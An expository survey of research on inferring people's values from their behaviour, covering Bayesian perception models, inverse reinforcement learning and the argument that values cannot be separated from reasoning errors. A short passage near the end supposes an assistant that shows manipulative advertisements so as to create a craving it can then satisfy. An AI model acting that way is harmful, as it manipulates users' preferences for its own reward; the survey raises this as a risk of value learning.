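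A belief and a goal are also hard to separate when somebody throws at a target and keeps landing short. They may expect targets to be closer than they are, or they may especially dislike throwing too far. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, simulated 100 data sets of this kind. Their estimates were inaccurate when they inferred both the expected distance and the dislike of overshooting, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. Fixing either one at its true value improved the estimate of the other.

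In a related simulation, where people might also fall short to save effort, they found a remedy that doesn't require this knowledge: blurring the target on half the trials. People rely more on their prior when they see badly, but their wish to save effort stays the same, so the two explanations predict different changes in behavior. Forty-five trials with a clear target and 45 with a blurred one gave good estimates of both the prior and the strength of the wish to save effort, better than 90 trials of either kind alone.

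The same researchers then fitted models with seven different cost functions to data from real people throwing bean bags, sliding a virtual puck and producing a set amount of force. For one person in the force task, the inferred prior changed greatly with the assumed cost function. For one person in the puck task, the data could not determine which cost function fitted best. A researcher who had tried only one cost function would have reported a single prior in each case and missed both problems.

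Yan, Chater and Sanborn (2026), in *PriorProbe*, try to avoid the trade-off by collecting evidence about the prior and the likelihood together. In one kind of trial, a person sees the name of an emotion and picks which of two faces shows it better. In the other, the person sees the chosen face and picks which of two emotion words describes it better. The trials alternate, each starting from the last answer, and over many trials the answers reveal both what the person thinks each emotion looks like and how common they expect it to be. The inferred priors helped a neural network predict how the same person would label ambiguous faces. However, the method assumes that people pick each option in proportion to its probability, and Eberhardt and Danks had complained that researchers seldom test assumptions like this.

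### When an experiment can recover everything

These studies worked with particular shapes of prior and particular tasks. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, proved general results with far fewer restrictions. (Michael Hahn, the first author, is not the Hahn who wrote *The Bayesian boom*.)

Their model covers tasks in which a person estimates one continuous quantity, such as the tilt of a bar. The true value θ produces an internal signal

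m = F(θ) + noise

where the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The function F is the encoding. Where F is steep, a small change in tilt makes a big change in the signal, so the person can tell similar tilts apart. The Fisher information, J(θ) = F′(θ)²/σ², measures this precision at each tilt. Encoding and noise together make up the likelihood. The person combines it with a prior and reports the estimate with the lowest expected loss, where

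loss = |estimate − θ|ᵏ

The exponent k sets how steeply the penalty rises with the size of the error. With k = 2, the penalty for an error of 10 degrees is four times the penalty for an error of 5 degrees, and the best estimate is the average of the person's updated beliefs. With k = 1, it is twice as large, and the best estimate is the median. As k approaches 0, all errors carry about the same penalty, and the best estimate is the single most probable value.

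The encoding is the easiest part to recover. An experimenter can do it at a single noise level, by showing a person two slightly different tilts many times and counting how often the larger tilt gets the larger answer. If the answers overlap heavily, the person's precision around those tilts is low. This works for any prior and loss, because neither changes which of two internal signals is larger.

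The prior comes from the person's systematic errors. When the noise is small and k = 2,

average error = (1/J) × (log prior)′ + (1/J)′

where the dash means the slope with respect to θ. The first term pulls answers towards values that the person thinks common. The second pushes them towards values at which the person's precision is lower. The observer knows J already and can measure the average error, so the only unknown left is the slope of the prior. Hahn and colleagues prove that the prior is also recoverable for other exponents, as long as the observer knows which exponent the person has.

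If the observer doesn't know k, the trade returns. Changing the exponent multiplies the second term by (k + 2)/4, and a suitable change in the prior cancels the difference exactly. A model with exponent k₁ and prior₁ then gives the same responses as one with exponent k₂ and

prior₂ ∝ prior₁ × J^((k₂ − k₁)/4)

(When the person reports the most probable value, the formula needs k = −1 in place of 0.) Suppose a person has k = 2 and expects all tilts equally, and J is four times as high for vertical bars as for diagonal ones. The prior that the observer infers depends on the exponent that the observer assumes:

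| Assumed loss | Inferred belief in vertical relative to diagonal |
|---|---|
| Most probable value | 0.35 |
| k = 1 | 0.71 |
| k = 2 (true) | 1 |
| k = 4 | 2 |
| k = 8 | 8 |

All five rows fit the responses equally well at a single, small noise level. An observer could conclude that the person hardly expects vertical bars or expects them nearly everywhere, and more trials would not reveal the mistake. The inferred prior depends on the assumed exponent unless J is the same for every tilt. In that case, the inferred prior is correct whatever exponent is assumed, although the exponent itself may stay unknown.

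Adding a second noise level usually lets the observer tell the prior and exponent apart. In the approximate formula for average error, every combination of prior and exponent predicts errors that grow in the same proportion as the noise increases. The exact errors contain smaller corrections that grow at different rates, so a prior that compensates for a wrong exponent at one noise level will usually fail to do so at another. Hahn and colleagues prove that two different noise levels, if both are small, identify the encoding, the prior and the exponent in almost every model of this kind, where the encoding and prior can be any smooth functions. The observer needs to know only that the noise levels differ, not how large they are, so showing the bar for a shorter time is enough. The result still holds if the person's hand movements add random errors, as long as those errors are symmetric.

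With realistic amounts of data, adding conditions also helps more than adding trials. In simulations with a single noise level, even 40,000 trials were not always enough to identify the right exponent. Spreading the same number of trials across four noise levels instead of one could help more than doubling the number of trials would.

### The models that stay ambiguous

"Almost every" here means that if one drew an encoding and a prior at random, independently of each other, the chance of getting an unidentifiable pair would be zero. But human minds are not random draws of this kind, and one of the unidentifiable pairs is a model that researchers routinely use.

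Under Weber's law, the smallest difference that people notice grows in proportion to the quantity. Someone who can just tell 10 seconds from 11 can just tell 20 from 22. The internal signal then behaves like the logarithm of the quantity. Researchers often combine this with a lognormal prior, meaning that the logarithm of the expected quantity follows a bell curve. Let that curve have center μ and variance V, and let the noise variance be N. For a person with k = 1,

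ln(estimate) = (V·m + N·μ) / (V + N)

and for a person with k = 2,

ln(estimate) = (V·m + N·(μ + V/2)) / (V + N)

The two formulas differ only in that μ + V/2 replaces μ. So a person with k = 2 responds exactly like a person with k = 1 whose prior is centered a little higher. For instance, if V is 0.16, someone with k = 2 and a prior median of 700 milliseconds gives the same answers as someone with k = 1 and a prior median of 758 milliseconds. The size of the shift doesn't depend on N, so changing the noise can't distinguish the two people.

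Hahn and colleagues checked this on data from people reproducing time intervals. Models with different exponents fitted the data almost equally well. The original experiment had only one noise level, so they simulated a version with four, but they still could not recover the exponent.

Their remedy is to change what people expect. Before the test, people could practice on intervals that are mostly short or long and seldom in between, until their prior has two peaks. The model would then no longer be one of the exceptions, and testing at several noise levels would identify the exponent. This worked in simulations that assumed practice changes the prior but not the loss. Nobody has yet tried it on people for this purpose.

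### What people's judgments of tilt revealed

The best test on human data used 9,936 trials that de Gardelle and colleagues had collected. On each trial, people saw striped patches for 20, 40, 80, 160 or 1,000 milliseconds and then reproduced their tilt. Shorter exposures make perception noisier, so the data contain five noise levels.

As the theory predicts, the encoding was easy to recover. Fits to about 1,000 trials from each exposure time showed higher precision for horizontal and vertical stripes than for diagonal ones, and the curves had much the same shape. The average curve also resembled the results of separate experiments in which people told similar tilts apart. Those experiments could have contradicted the fitted encoding, so the agreement is good evidence that it describes something real about vision.

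The loss was much harder to recover from trials at a single exposure time. With 2,000 trials, the log-likelihood (a measure of how well a model predicts the data) generally differed by less than 5 between the best and worst exponents. When the same number of trials came from two exposure times, the difference could exceed 20 if people saw much better in one condition than the other, but two similar exposure times helped less.

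When all five exposure times were fitted together, high exponents such as 8 fitted best. Many earlier studies had assumed an exponent of 2, which is squared error. The fitted prior was close to uniform, which matches the tilts that people saw in the experiment. An observer who assumed squared error would have inferred a different prior and had no reason to doubt it.

### How far this helps with values

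These results answer part of the critics' objection. Bayesian models of perception are underconstrained by data from one noise level, but mostly not by data from several. However, the proofs assume that the person is Bayesian in the way the model specifies. Hahn and colleagues suggest simulating responses from the fitted model and checking that they show the same errors and variability as the real ones, which would catch some failures of this assumption but not all. If the observer drops the restrictions on how beliefs and goals produce behavior, a much more general impossibility result applies.

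The family of losses is also narrow, since missing by 5 degrees to the left is always as bad as missing by 5 degrees to the right. Hahn and colleagues leave lopsided losses to future work, such as those for catching a train, where arriving five minutes late is far worse than arriving five minutes early. Their results also don't cover beliefs about many quantities at once, or about separate possibilities such as whether a dish is on the menu.

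More fundamentally, a person's loss function in a perception task doesn't reveal their values. An exponent of 8 means that they try hard to avoid large errors when judging stripes, but it doesn't show whether they care about stripes. Multiplying every loss by ten would leave every response unchanged, so the experiment can't show how much being right matters to them or what they would give up for it.

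The experimental design, which changes what people believe without changing what they want, carries over better than the theorem does. Suppose B puts a sign in the window that is four times as likely to appear when the dish is on, and the person knows this. On days with the sign, a person who values the dish at 2 raises their estimate of the chance that it is on from 31% to 64%, and goes to A 67% of the time. A person who values it at 4 raises their estimate from 15% to 42%, and goes to A 58% of the time. The observer can now tell the two apart, although doing so reliably may take a few hundred such lunches.

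This calculation needs more knowledge than the tilt experiments did, because the observer has to know how informative the sign is and that the person uses Bayes' rule to interpret it. If the observer knows only that the sign makes the dish seem more likely, the ambiguity comes back, because going from 31% to 64% with R = 2 has the same effect on behavior as going from 15% to 32% with R = 4. A lunch yields only one choice between two places, whereas a tilt experiment yields a distribution of answers for each of many tilts, so an unknown change in belief is less likely to hide the difference there.

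### Choices with later consequences

When an action affects what happens later, the observer must also infer how much the person cares about the future. Suppose the prize at B is a free meal next month. Its value today is γqR, where γ is the discount factor. Someone who seldom goes to B may not want the meal much, may doubt that it will come, or may hate waiting. If they value the meal at 4, give it a 31% chance of coming and halve its value for the delay, the result is about 0.61, the same as before.

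Rawat and Rust count the unknowns in the general case. With S situations and A possible actions in each, behavior supplies S(A − 1) numbers: the probability of each action in each situation, less one per situation because the probabilities add up to 1. The unknowns come to

1 + S(A − 1) + S²A

for the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs about which situation will follow each action. With 10 situations and 2 actions, the observer has 10 numbers from which to work out 211. Some of the 200 beliefs are redundant, since the chances of what follows an action also add up to 1, but 180 would remain. More data would measure the 10 numbers more accurately without adding an eleventh.

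Economists usually separate beliefs from goals by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate the beliefs from what actually happened, fix the discount factor in advance, and infer the rewards from behavior. But this leads them to mistake any false belief for a preference. If B serves the dish on 31% of days but the person believes the figure is 15%, an observer who assumes rational expectations will conclude that R, the dish's worth to that person, is 2 when it is actually 4. Some newer machine-learning methods learn directly from recorded sequences of events instead of estimating the probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations, though less visibly.

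Researchers can also assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. In 2025, Anderson and colleagues did this with professional tennis players. They assumed that servers want only to win the game, then inferred from the direction of their serves what they believed about their chances. They concluded that servers played suboptimally because of distorted beliefs. For professionals, wanting to win is a safer assumption than most. But if servers also hate looking foolish, as Bar-Eli and colleagues suggested goalkeepers do, this method would misclassify that aversion as a false belief about tennis.

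Changing the environment can replace some of these assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that rewards are identifiable, up to a constant, if the observer sees the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. On the walk to lunch, for instance, roadworks could reveal whether there is a hidden bonus for setting out towards the corner. If the person gives up and eats at their desk, there isn't one. The observer must still know the consequences of actions in both environments. For a person, that means knowing what they believe the consequences to be, since somebody who hasn't heard about the roadworks will set out as usual.

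Yao and colleagues' method can identify both the rewards and the discount factor from observations of experts who plan over different lengths of time. It is better suited to the laboratory than to everyday life, because it is rare to find two people who have the same tastes but different planning horizons.

An observer can make some predictions without separating beliefs from goals. If B started serving the dish twice as often, and the person's belief doubled to match, the person would choose A 68% of the time whether R is 2 or 4. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found in 2021 that important classes of predictions hold for every reward function that fits the data. Such predictions might be enough for a restaurant owner planning next month's menu. But an assistant deciding whether to phone ahead needs to separate the person's beliefs from their goals, because the call would change the belief by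 a different proportion depending on whether R is 2 or 4.

### Noisy Bayesians and precise non-Bayesians

So far the person has used Bayes' rule correctly, though sometimes with odd starting beliefs. The observer's job is harder when they must also allow for mistakes in the person's reasoning, even in a laboratory task where the probabilities are known and the goal is obvious.

Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalyzed an experiment that El-Gamal and Grether had run on students in California. An experimenter secretly chose one of two bingo cages by a random method with known odds. In cage A two thirds of the balls bore the letter N, and in cage B half of them did. The students saw six balls from the chosen cage and said which cage was more likely. Mu and colleagues modeled a student's belief as

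log odds of A = c + w₁ × (log evidence ratio) + w₂ × (log prior odds)

For a perfect Bayesian, c is 0 and both weights are 1. A student gives the balls too much weight relative to the prior odds when w₁ is greater than w₂, and too little when it is smaller. The student then picks a cage using the noisy-rational formula.

If a student's choices contain no noise, they reveal little about the student's beliefs. A student with both weights at 0.5 underreacts to everything but always ends up on the same side of 50% as a perfect Bayesian, and so makes the same choices. Noisy choices can in principle reveal more, because hesitation shows how confident the student is. Mu and colleagues prove that noisy choices identify the beliefs if the experiment includes prior odds close enough to certainty.

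In practice it helps very little. They compare a student with both weights at 0.8 and a noise level of 0.2 with one whose weights and noise are all a hundred times smaller. If the cages are equally likely beforehand and all six balls are marked N, the first student is 80% sure of cage A and picks it 95% of the time, while the second is 50.3% sure and picks it 97% of the time. If four of the six balls are marked N, both pick cage A about 66% of the time. The first student is a slightly cautious Bayesian who sometimes makes mistakes, while the second learns almost nothing from the evidence but acts very precisely on tiny differences in belief. With at most 20 choices per student, nobody could tell them apart.

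Whether the real students appeared biased depended on where Mu and colleagues put the noise in their model. When they put it in the final choice, the typical student gave the balls too much weight compared with the prior odds, with w₁ at 2.38 and w₂ at 1.86. When they put it in the calculation of the odds, the weights were 1.05 and 0.97, and they could not reject the hypothesis that students were Bayesians with noise. The first model fitted clearly better, which is a reason to prefer its estimates. But the evidence for bias rests on a comparison of only two models of error, and a third might change the conclusion.

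It is much easier to determine how well the students chose than what they believed. Their chance of picking the right cage averaged 92 to 94% of a perfect Bayesian's, and one can calculate this figure from their choices without knowing their beliefs.

How much the students wanted to be right is as hard to infer as their beliefs, because here too we can estimate only the ratio of reward to noise from their choices. Some students could earn a $10 bonus for a correct answer, and their estimated noise was lower. They may have been more careful, or they may have been no more careful than the others but wanted the $10.

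## Why behavior alone cannot separate values from reasoning errors

The bingo students looked biased under one of the researchers' two models of error but not under the other. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that without assuming a particular model of error, an observer of someone's behavior cannot rule out any reward function as a description of that person's values. They also argued that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, doesn't solve the problem.

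### Every reward fits every policy

In their setup, a person is a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function with values between −1 and 1 and p is a behavior model, which they call a planner. The planner includes all of the person's skills, biases and bad habits. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p turns R into π (p(R) = π).

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes an "easy goal inference problem" in which an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Watching the person further cannot help, because the table already shows what they would do in every situation. Christiano thinks that even this problem is wide open.

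The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. The policy constrains the planner almost as little as it constrains the reward function, because any planner that can output π does so for some reward function.

The trouble shows up in the likelihood, which now has to average over planners:

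P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

P(p) is how plausible the observer found each planner before seeing any behavior. The likelihood is undefined without it, but including it means the observer's starting opinions always influence the conclusion. Two compatible pairs both give the observed policy a probability of 1, so the odds between them stay at their starting value. In the first lunch example, a hundred lunches were enough to outweigh the prior, but no number of lunches would be enough here.

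An assistant that acts without knowing R can do very badly. Its regret is the gap between the reward it achieves and the most it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, who proved that whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible.

If R is a candidate reward function, so is −R. Suppose that under R the best policy scores H, the worst scores L and the assistant's scores V. The assistant's regret is H − V if R is right. It is V − L if −R is right, because reversing the rewards makes the worst policy the best. The two regrets add up to H − L, so the larger is at least (H − L)/2. For instance, if one of restaurants A and B is worth 1 and the other −1, but the assistant can't tell which, always ordering from A risks a regret of 2 per lunch. Alternating guarantees an average regret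 of 1, and no other plan has a better worst case.

### Five accounts of the same lunches

Suppose a person goes to A after a calm morning and to B after a stressful one. A friend explains that the person prefers A but acts on impulse under stress. The table compares this account with four others that fit the same behavior. The last column shows what an assistant maximizing each account's rewards would order after a calm morning and after a stressful one.

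| Account | Rewards for A and B, calm | Rewards for A and B, stressed | How the person chooses | Assistant orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend's | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | Best option when calm, worst when stressed | A, A |
| No values | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Fixed habits, whatever the rewards | Anything |
| Perfect maximizer | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Always the best option | A, B |
| Perfect minimizer | −1 and 0 | 0 and −1 | Always the worst option | B, A |
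| The friend's, reversed | −1 and 0 | −1 and 0 | Worst option when calm, best when stressed | B, B |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle accounts degenerate. In the first, the person wants nothing and acts from habit. In the second, the person wants to do exactly what they did, and succeeds every time. In the third, the person hates doing exactly what they did, and fails every time. An observer can construct these accounts for any policy without knowing anything about the person. The reward that Rawat and Rust built from the logarithms of choice probabilities is similar to the second account, except that the person is noisily rational rather than a perfect maximizer.

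The reversed account could be true, because some people eat sensibly out of duty and go where they really want to only when they are too tired to resist. An observer who knows only the two habits has no reason to prefer the friend's story to this one.

The recommendations from the five accounts cover all four possible ways to assign two restaurants to two kinds of morning, yet the accounts predict the person's own choices equally well. In a later post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong relates this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict it. Any of the five accounts would work for prediction, but an assistant trying to satisfy the person's preferences has to choose one.

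### Why the shortest explanation doesn't help

The degenerate accounts look contrived, so a preference for simplicity might be expected to eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing.

Any compatible pair yields the policy in one easy step, by applying p to R. The policy therefore cannot be much more complex than the pair:

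K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a little

In the other direction, a few extra instructions turn a program for the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the perfect maximizer, the instructions are to give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy would do, 0 for anything else, and then pick the action with the highest reward. So

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a little

Together, these inequalities imply that the degenerate pairs are at most a small constant more complex than the simplest compatible pair. The friend's account and its reversal are also about equally complex, since adding two minus signs turns a program for either into a program for the other.

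Other measures of simplicity do little better. Counting running time as well as length penalizes the perfect maximizer if its planner must run the policy once for every available action to find the one that earns the reward, but a planner that can read the reward function's code could find the policy inside it and run it just once. The account with no values doesn't have this extra running time in the first place. Penalizing the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because in each degenerate pair one of the two is trivial. Requiring both to be similarly complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as a person who follows fixed habits after calm mornings and perfectly maximizes after stressful ones.

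### What the proof leaves open

These results depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but the constant can be enormous. For example, a language could use the symbol 0 for the friend's account and require a million symbols for every other account. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results for "c-reasonable" languages, in which the conversions between pairs add at most c to the length. Ordinary programming languages easily qualify for a modest c because picking the best action takes only a short loop. A language that favored the right account would not qualify, and its designer would already have to know which account was right.

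A more serious gap is that "about as simple" may not be close enough. In the usual Bayesian version of Occam's razor, each additional bit of program length halves the prior probability. If the friend's account were the simplest and the degenerate ones were 20 bits longer, it would start out about a million times as probable as any of them. To show that the razor favors the wrong account, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the account people would find reasonable to be considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is and give informal arguments.

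They point out that human bias is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the size of this effect for chocolate, wine and everything else. They add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer values from behavior.

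These two arguments show that a reasonable account is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the behavior. The history of the universe is also complex, and one could describe it with an empty starting state and a law that lists every event. This description would be only slightly longer than the history itself, but physicists don't worry about such theories because they expect the real laws and starting state to be far shorter. Similarly, the shortest program for a person's behavior may store some goals and plan how to reach them. The reasonable account might then be the simplest, and the degenerate ones slightly longer because they have to be built from it. The theorems don't settle whether human brains work this way, which is a question for neuroscience.

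Their remaining argument, which is better, is that people disagree about what the reasonable account is even when they agree about the behavior. Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. Slovic and Tversky (1974) found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people violate standard decision theory, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So an account of someone's biases also contains information about whoever judged them to be biases, and that information is not in the behavior. If two cultures give different accounts of the same person, Occam's razor can favor at most one of them.

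The reversal of signs is a problem even if the conjecture is false. An assistant has to choose between the friend's account and its reversal, whereas physicists don't have to choose between a theory and a version of it with two minus signs that cancel, since both make the same predictions. The proof gives no reason to expect the right account of the friend to be shorter.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) disputes that values are irreducibly complex. Many values serve other values, so an observer who knows some of them can infer others. For example, someone who wants a flu vaccine usually wants it in order to stay well. The paper argues that such inferences extend to outcomes nobody has observed, such as new kinds of catastrophe. If so, the reward function may be much more compact than it looks. But the method assumes that people want the means to their ends,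 which is already an assumption about the planner.

### How this fits with the identification theorems

Hahn, Wang and Wei proved that behavior at two noise levels identifies a person's prior and loss function, while Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even unlimited behavior cannot identify a person's values. The theorems are consistent because they allow different planners. Hahn and colleagues assumed that the person is a Bayesian who tries to make errors small, and asked which prior and loss function that Bayesian has. Armstrong and Mindermann allowed every planner, including those of people who try to make their errors large.

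The noisy-rational model rules out some explanations of behavior by restricting the planner. If a person picks A on 80% of days, the model fits their choices with β = 1 and a reward gap of 1.39 in favor of A. It fits them equally well with β = −1 and the same gap in favor of B, which would mean the person tends to choose what they like less. Researchers exclude this second explanation by requiring β to be positive. The model also excludes the explanation that the person has no values, because it predicts a 50/50 split when all the rewards are zero. More generally, if a family of planners includes the reverse of each of its members, behavior alone cannot show whether the person likes or dislikes what they choose.

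Observing people in new environments doesn't remove the need for such restrictions. Cao and colleagues prove that rewards are identifiable from two environments, but their proof assumes the planner is known. Without that assumption, the observer can add what the person does in the second environment to the list of habits.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They compare the need for these assumptions to David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Since people routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, they conclude that people must share some normative assumptions. Requiring β to be positive is a normative assumption so mild that few researchers would think to mention it.

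In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Rohin Shah suggests that one option is to build a specific model of human mistakes into the learner. Christiano thinks this would be about as hard as modeling human behavior completely. Machine-learning researchers normally prefer the model that predicts better, but even a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person. Christiano calls the model of mistakes "the main affair" because a machine can do better than the person only if it knows which parts of their behavior to discard.

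A broad family of models leaves the values undetermined, while a narrow one is probably false. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible to capture the true relationship between preferences and behavior in a simple model. Even a well-chosen family may not be enough. Many psychologists think that people discount hyperbolically, so a day's delay matters much more to them when it starts now than when it starts in a month. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, found that such people's behavior generally doesn't reveal enough about the rewards to identify the best policy.

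*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions the premise, shared by all these families, that people approximately maximize the satisfaction of their preferences. If the premise is false, there may be no correct pair to find, and an observer who chooses one is partly deciding what the person's values are.

### Looking inside the person, or asking them

The theorems concern policies, so information about how a person arrives at their choices might get around them. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but each leads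 her to call when combined with the matching belief about Bob's cards.

If Alice were a computer program whose variable names meant what they appeared to mean, an observer could read the code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when she was likely to win or likely to lose. Neurons have no names, so an observer couldn't read a brain in the same way. Steven Byrnes, in an exchange with Armstrong, guessed that Armstrong would say even a perfect model of a brain was no help without a further function that translated brain states into beliefs, preferences and biases.

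Sometimes even fully understanding how an agent works does not settle what it values. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a machine whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. One could say that the machine wants to press the first button and the switch interferes, that it wants to press the second and the switch lets it, or that the switch changes what it wants. Human brains may contain much better clues than this machine does, such as separate systems for wanting and planning, but someone would still have to decide that those systems represent the person's values.

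Asking people what they want raises a similar difficulty, because answering is also behavior. Suppose the person says after a stressful lunch at B that they should have gone to A. The remark is honest regret on the friend's account, another product of the sense of duty on the reversed account, and another habit on the account with no values. It supports the friend's account only if the observer assumes that people's calm statements about their values are usually true.

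In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader proposed that an AI could first learn how people want their lives to go, then learn their other values from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this assumes people may be mistaken about everything except how they want their lives to go. He thought this assumption was better than most models of mistakes, but possibly wrong. For example, people say they want to be free from manipulation, but they might be better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about. The reader agreed that their own ideas about how they wanted their life to go were almost certainly mistaken.

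### Settling for a nearly right answer

An assistant that only has to match a person's performance doesn't need to separate values from errors, since it can copy the person's policy. Even an assistant that has to do better may not need the exact reward function. Christiano thinks existing methods work well enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of error is roughly right. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. Shah also thought a slightly wrong utility function might still lead to a great future.

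*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies how closely a learner's values must match people's true values. In its simplest model, the two may differ on a limited share of possible outcomes. The learner's values are called catastrophic if optimizing for them without limit always leads to the worst outcome by people's standards. If people regard no outcome as perfect, a single wrong value is enough to make the learner's values catastrophic. For example, people might value the four possible settings of a railway junction at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. A learner that gets the first three values exactly right but values the last at 1 will choose the setting that causes the crash.

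The requirement is looser when people regard many outcomes as perfect. If 300 of 1,000 outcomes were perfect and the rest varied in value, a learner could be wrong about any 300 outcomes without its values being catastrophic in this sense. These results describe the worst possible errors, and a real learner's may be much milder. Cross and colleagues recommend limiting how hard an AI optimizes, for instance by having it pick from the top few percent of actions instead of always taking the best. This is a sensible precaution against small errors in the reward function, but it doesn't help much if the learner has the signs of the rewards reversed, because its top few percent would then be the worst few percent for the person.

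Small doubts about someone's values can also matter more when the assistant can change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they love the product. Suppose the best lunch available is worth 0.5 to someone, and advertising could make them crave fries. Fries are worth 1 if the craving counts as a real value and 0.49 if it doesn't. An assistant that is 95% sure the craving doesn't count still runs the advertisements, because the expected value of creating the craving and supplying the fries is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.49 ≈ 0.52, which is more than 0.5.

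## What a wrong model of the person does to the inferred values

An observer who commits to one behavior model avoids the impossibility result, but the model may be wrong about the person. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. A model could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what this person values.

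Evans and colleagues studied people who hold false beliefs and people who make plans they later abandon. They explained the abandoned plans by hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd).

In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut store on the way and eats there instead. Suppose k is 1, the donut is worth 6 and is 5 steps away, and the café meal is worth 10 and is 8 steps away. At the start, the donut's discounted value is 6/6 = 1 and the meal's is 10/9 = 1.11, so Alice heads for the café. When she reaches the donut store, the donut's discounted value is 6, while the meal is still 3 steps away and its discounted value is only 10/4 = 2.5, so she eats the donut. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

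A noisy-rational observer can explain these walks only as noise. Alice's route makes no sense even for someone who prefers donuts, because another branch of the same store was closer. Evans and colleagues built a learner that accounts for tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise together. From Alice's walk, it infers that she either chooses very erratically or prefers the café enough to set out for it but not enough to resist the donuts. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, her walk may also be explained by her wanting noodles and not knowing it was closed.

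The most telling test used three walks by one person, two ending at the donut store and one at the café. A learner that ignored temptation inferred a preference for donuts and attributed the café visit to noise. A learner that allowed for temptation put the probability that the person preferred the café at 59%. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 27 (54%) also judged that the person preferred the café. This suggests that they did more than count visits, but it is weak evidence that they agreed with the learner, because random guessing would produce about the same split.

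The judges' explanations are better evidence. After seeing the walker choose the café twice, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people, who saw no earlier walks and wrote their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The learner also assigned those explanations higher probability. As in the maze experiments, though, the researchers invented the walkers, so this agreement can't show that the learner would be right about a real person.

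### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose a person likes restaurant A better than B by 1.39 and, with β = 1, goes to A on 80% of days. If the visits to B are random slips, a noisy-rational observer's estimate gets closer to 1.39 as the observer sees more lunches.

Suppose that the way to A leads past B, and that on 60% of days the smell from B's kitchen draws the person in. They reach A on only 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of days. The same observer calculates ln(0.32/0.68) = −0.75 and concludes that the person prefers B. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.7 after ten lunches, so the observer should still have doubts, but it falls to about 0.07 after a thousand, leaving the observer almost certain of a preference the person doesn't have.

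Random errors in a person's choices average out because they are independent and the model allows for them. A systematic error pushes choices the same way each time, so more data of the same kind only makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer about what the person values.

### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

Some wrong models are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which ones in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for an observer with unlimited data. The person turns their true reward function into behavior in one way, but the observer assumes they do it in another, and looks for a reward function that would produce the same behavior under that assumption. The observer may want only to identify the person's best policies, or to rank all policies correctly.

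| Observer's model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Person always acts optimally | None | None |
| Noisy-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Reward plus a bonus for unpredictability | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

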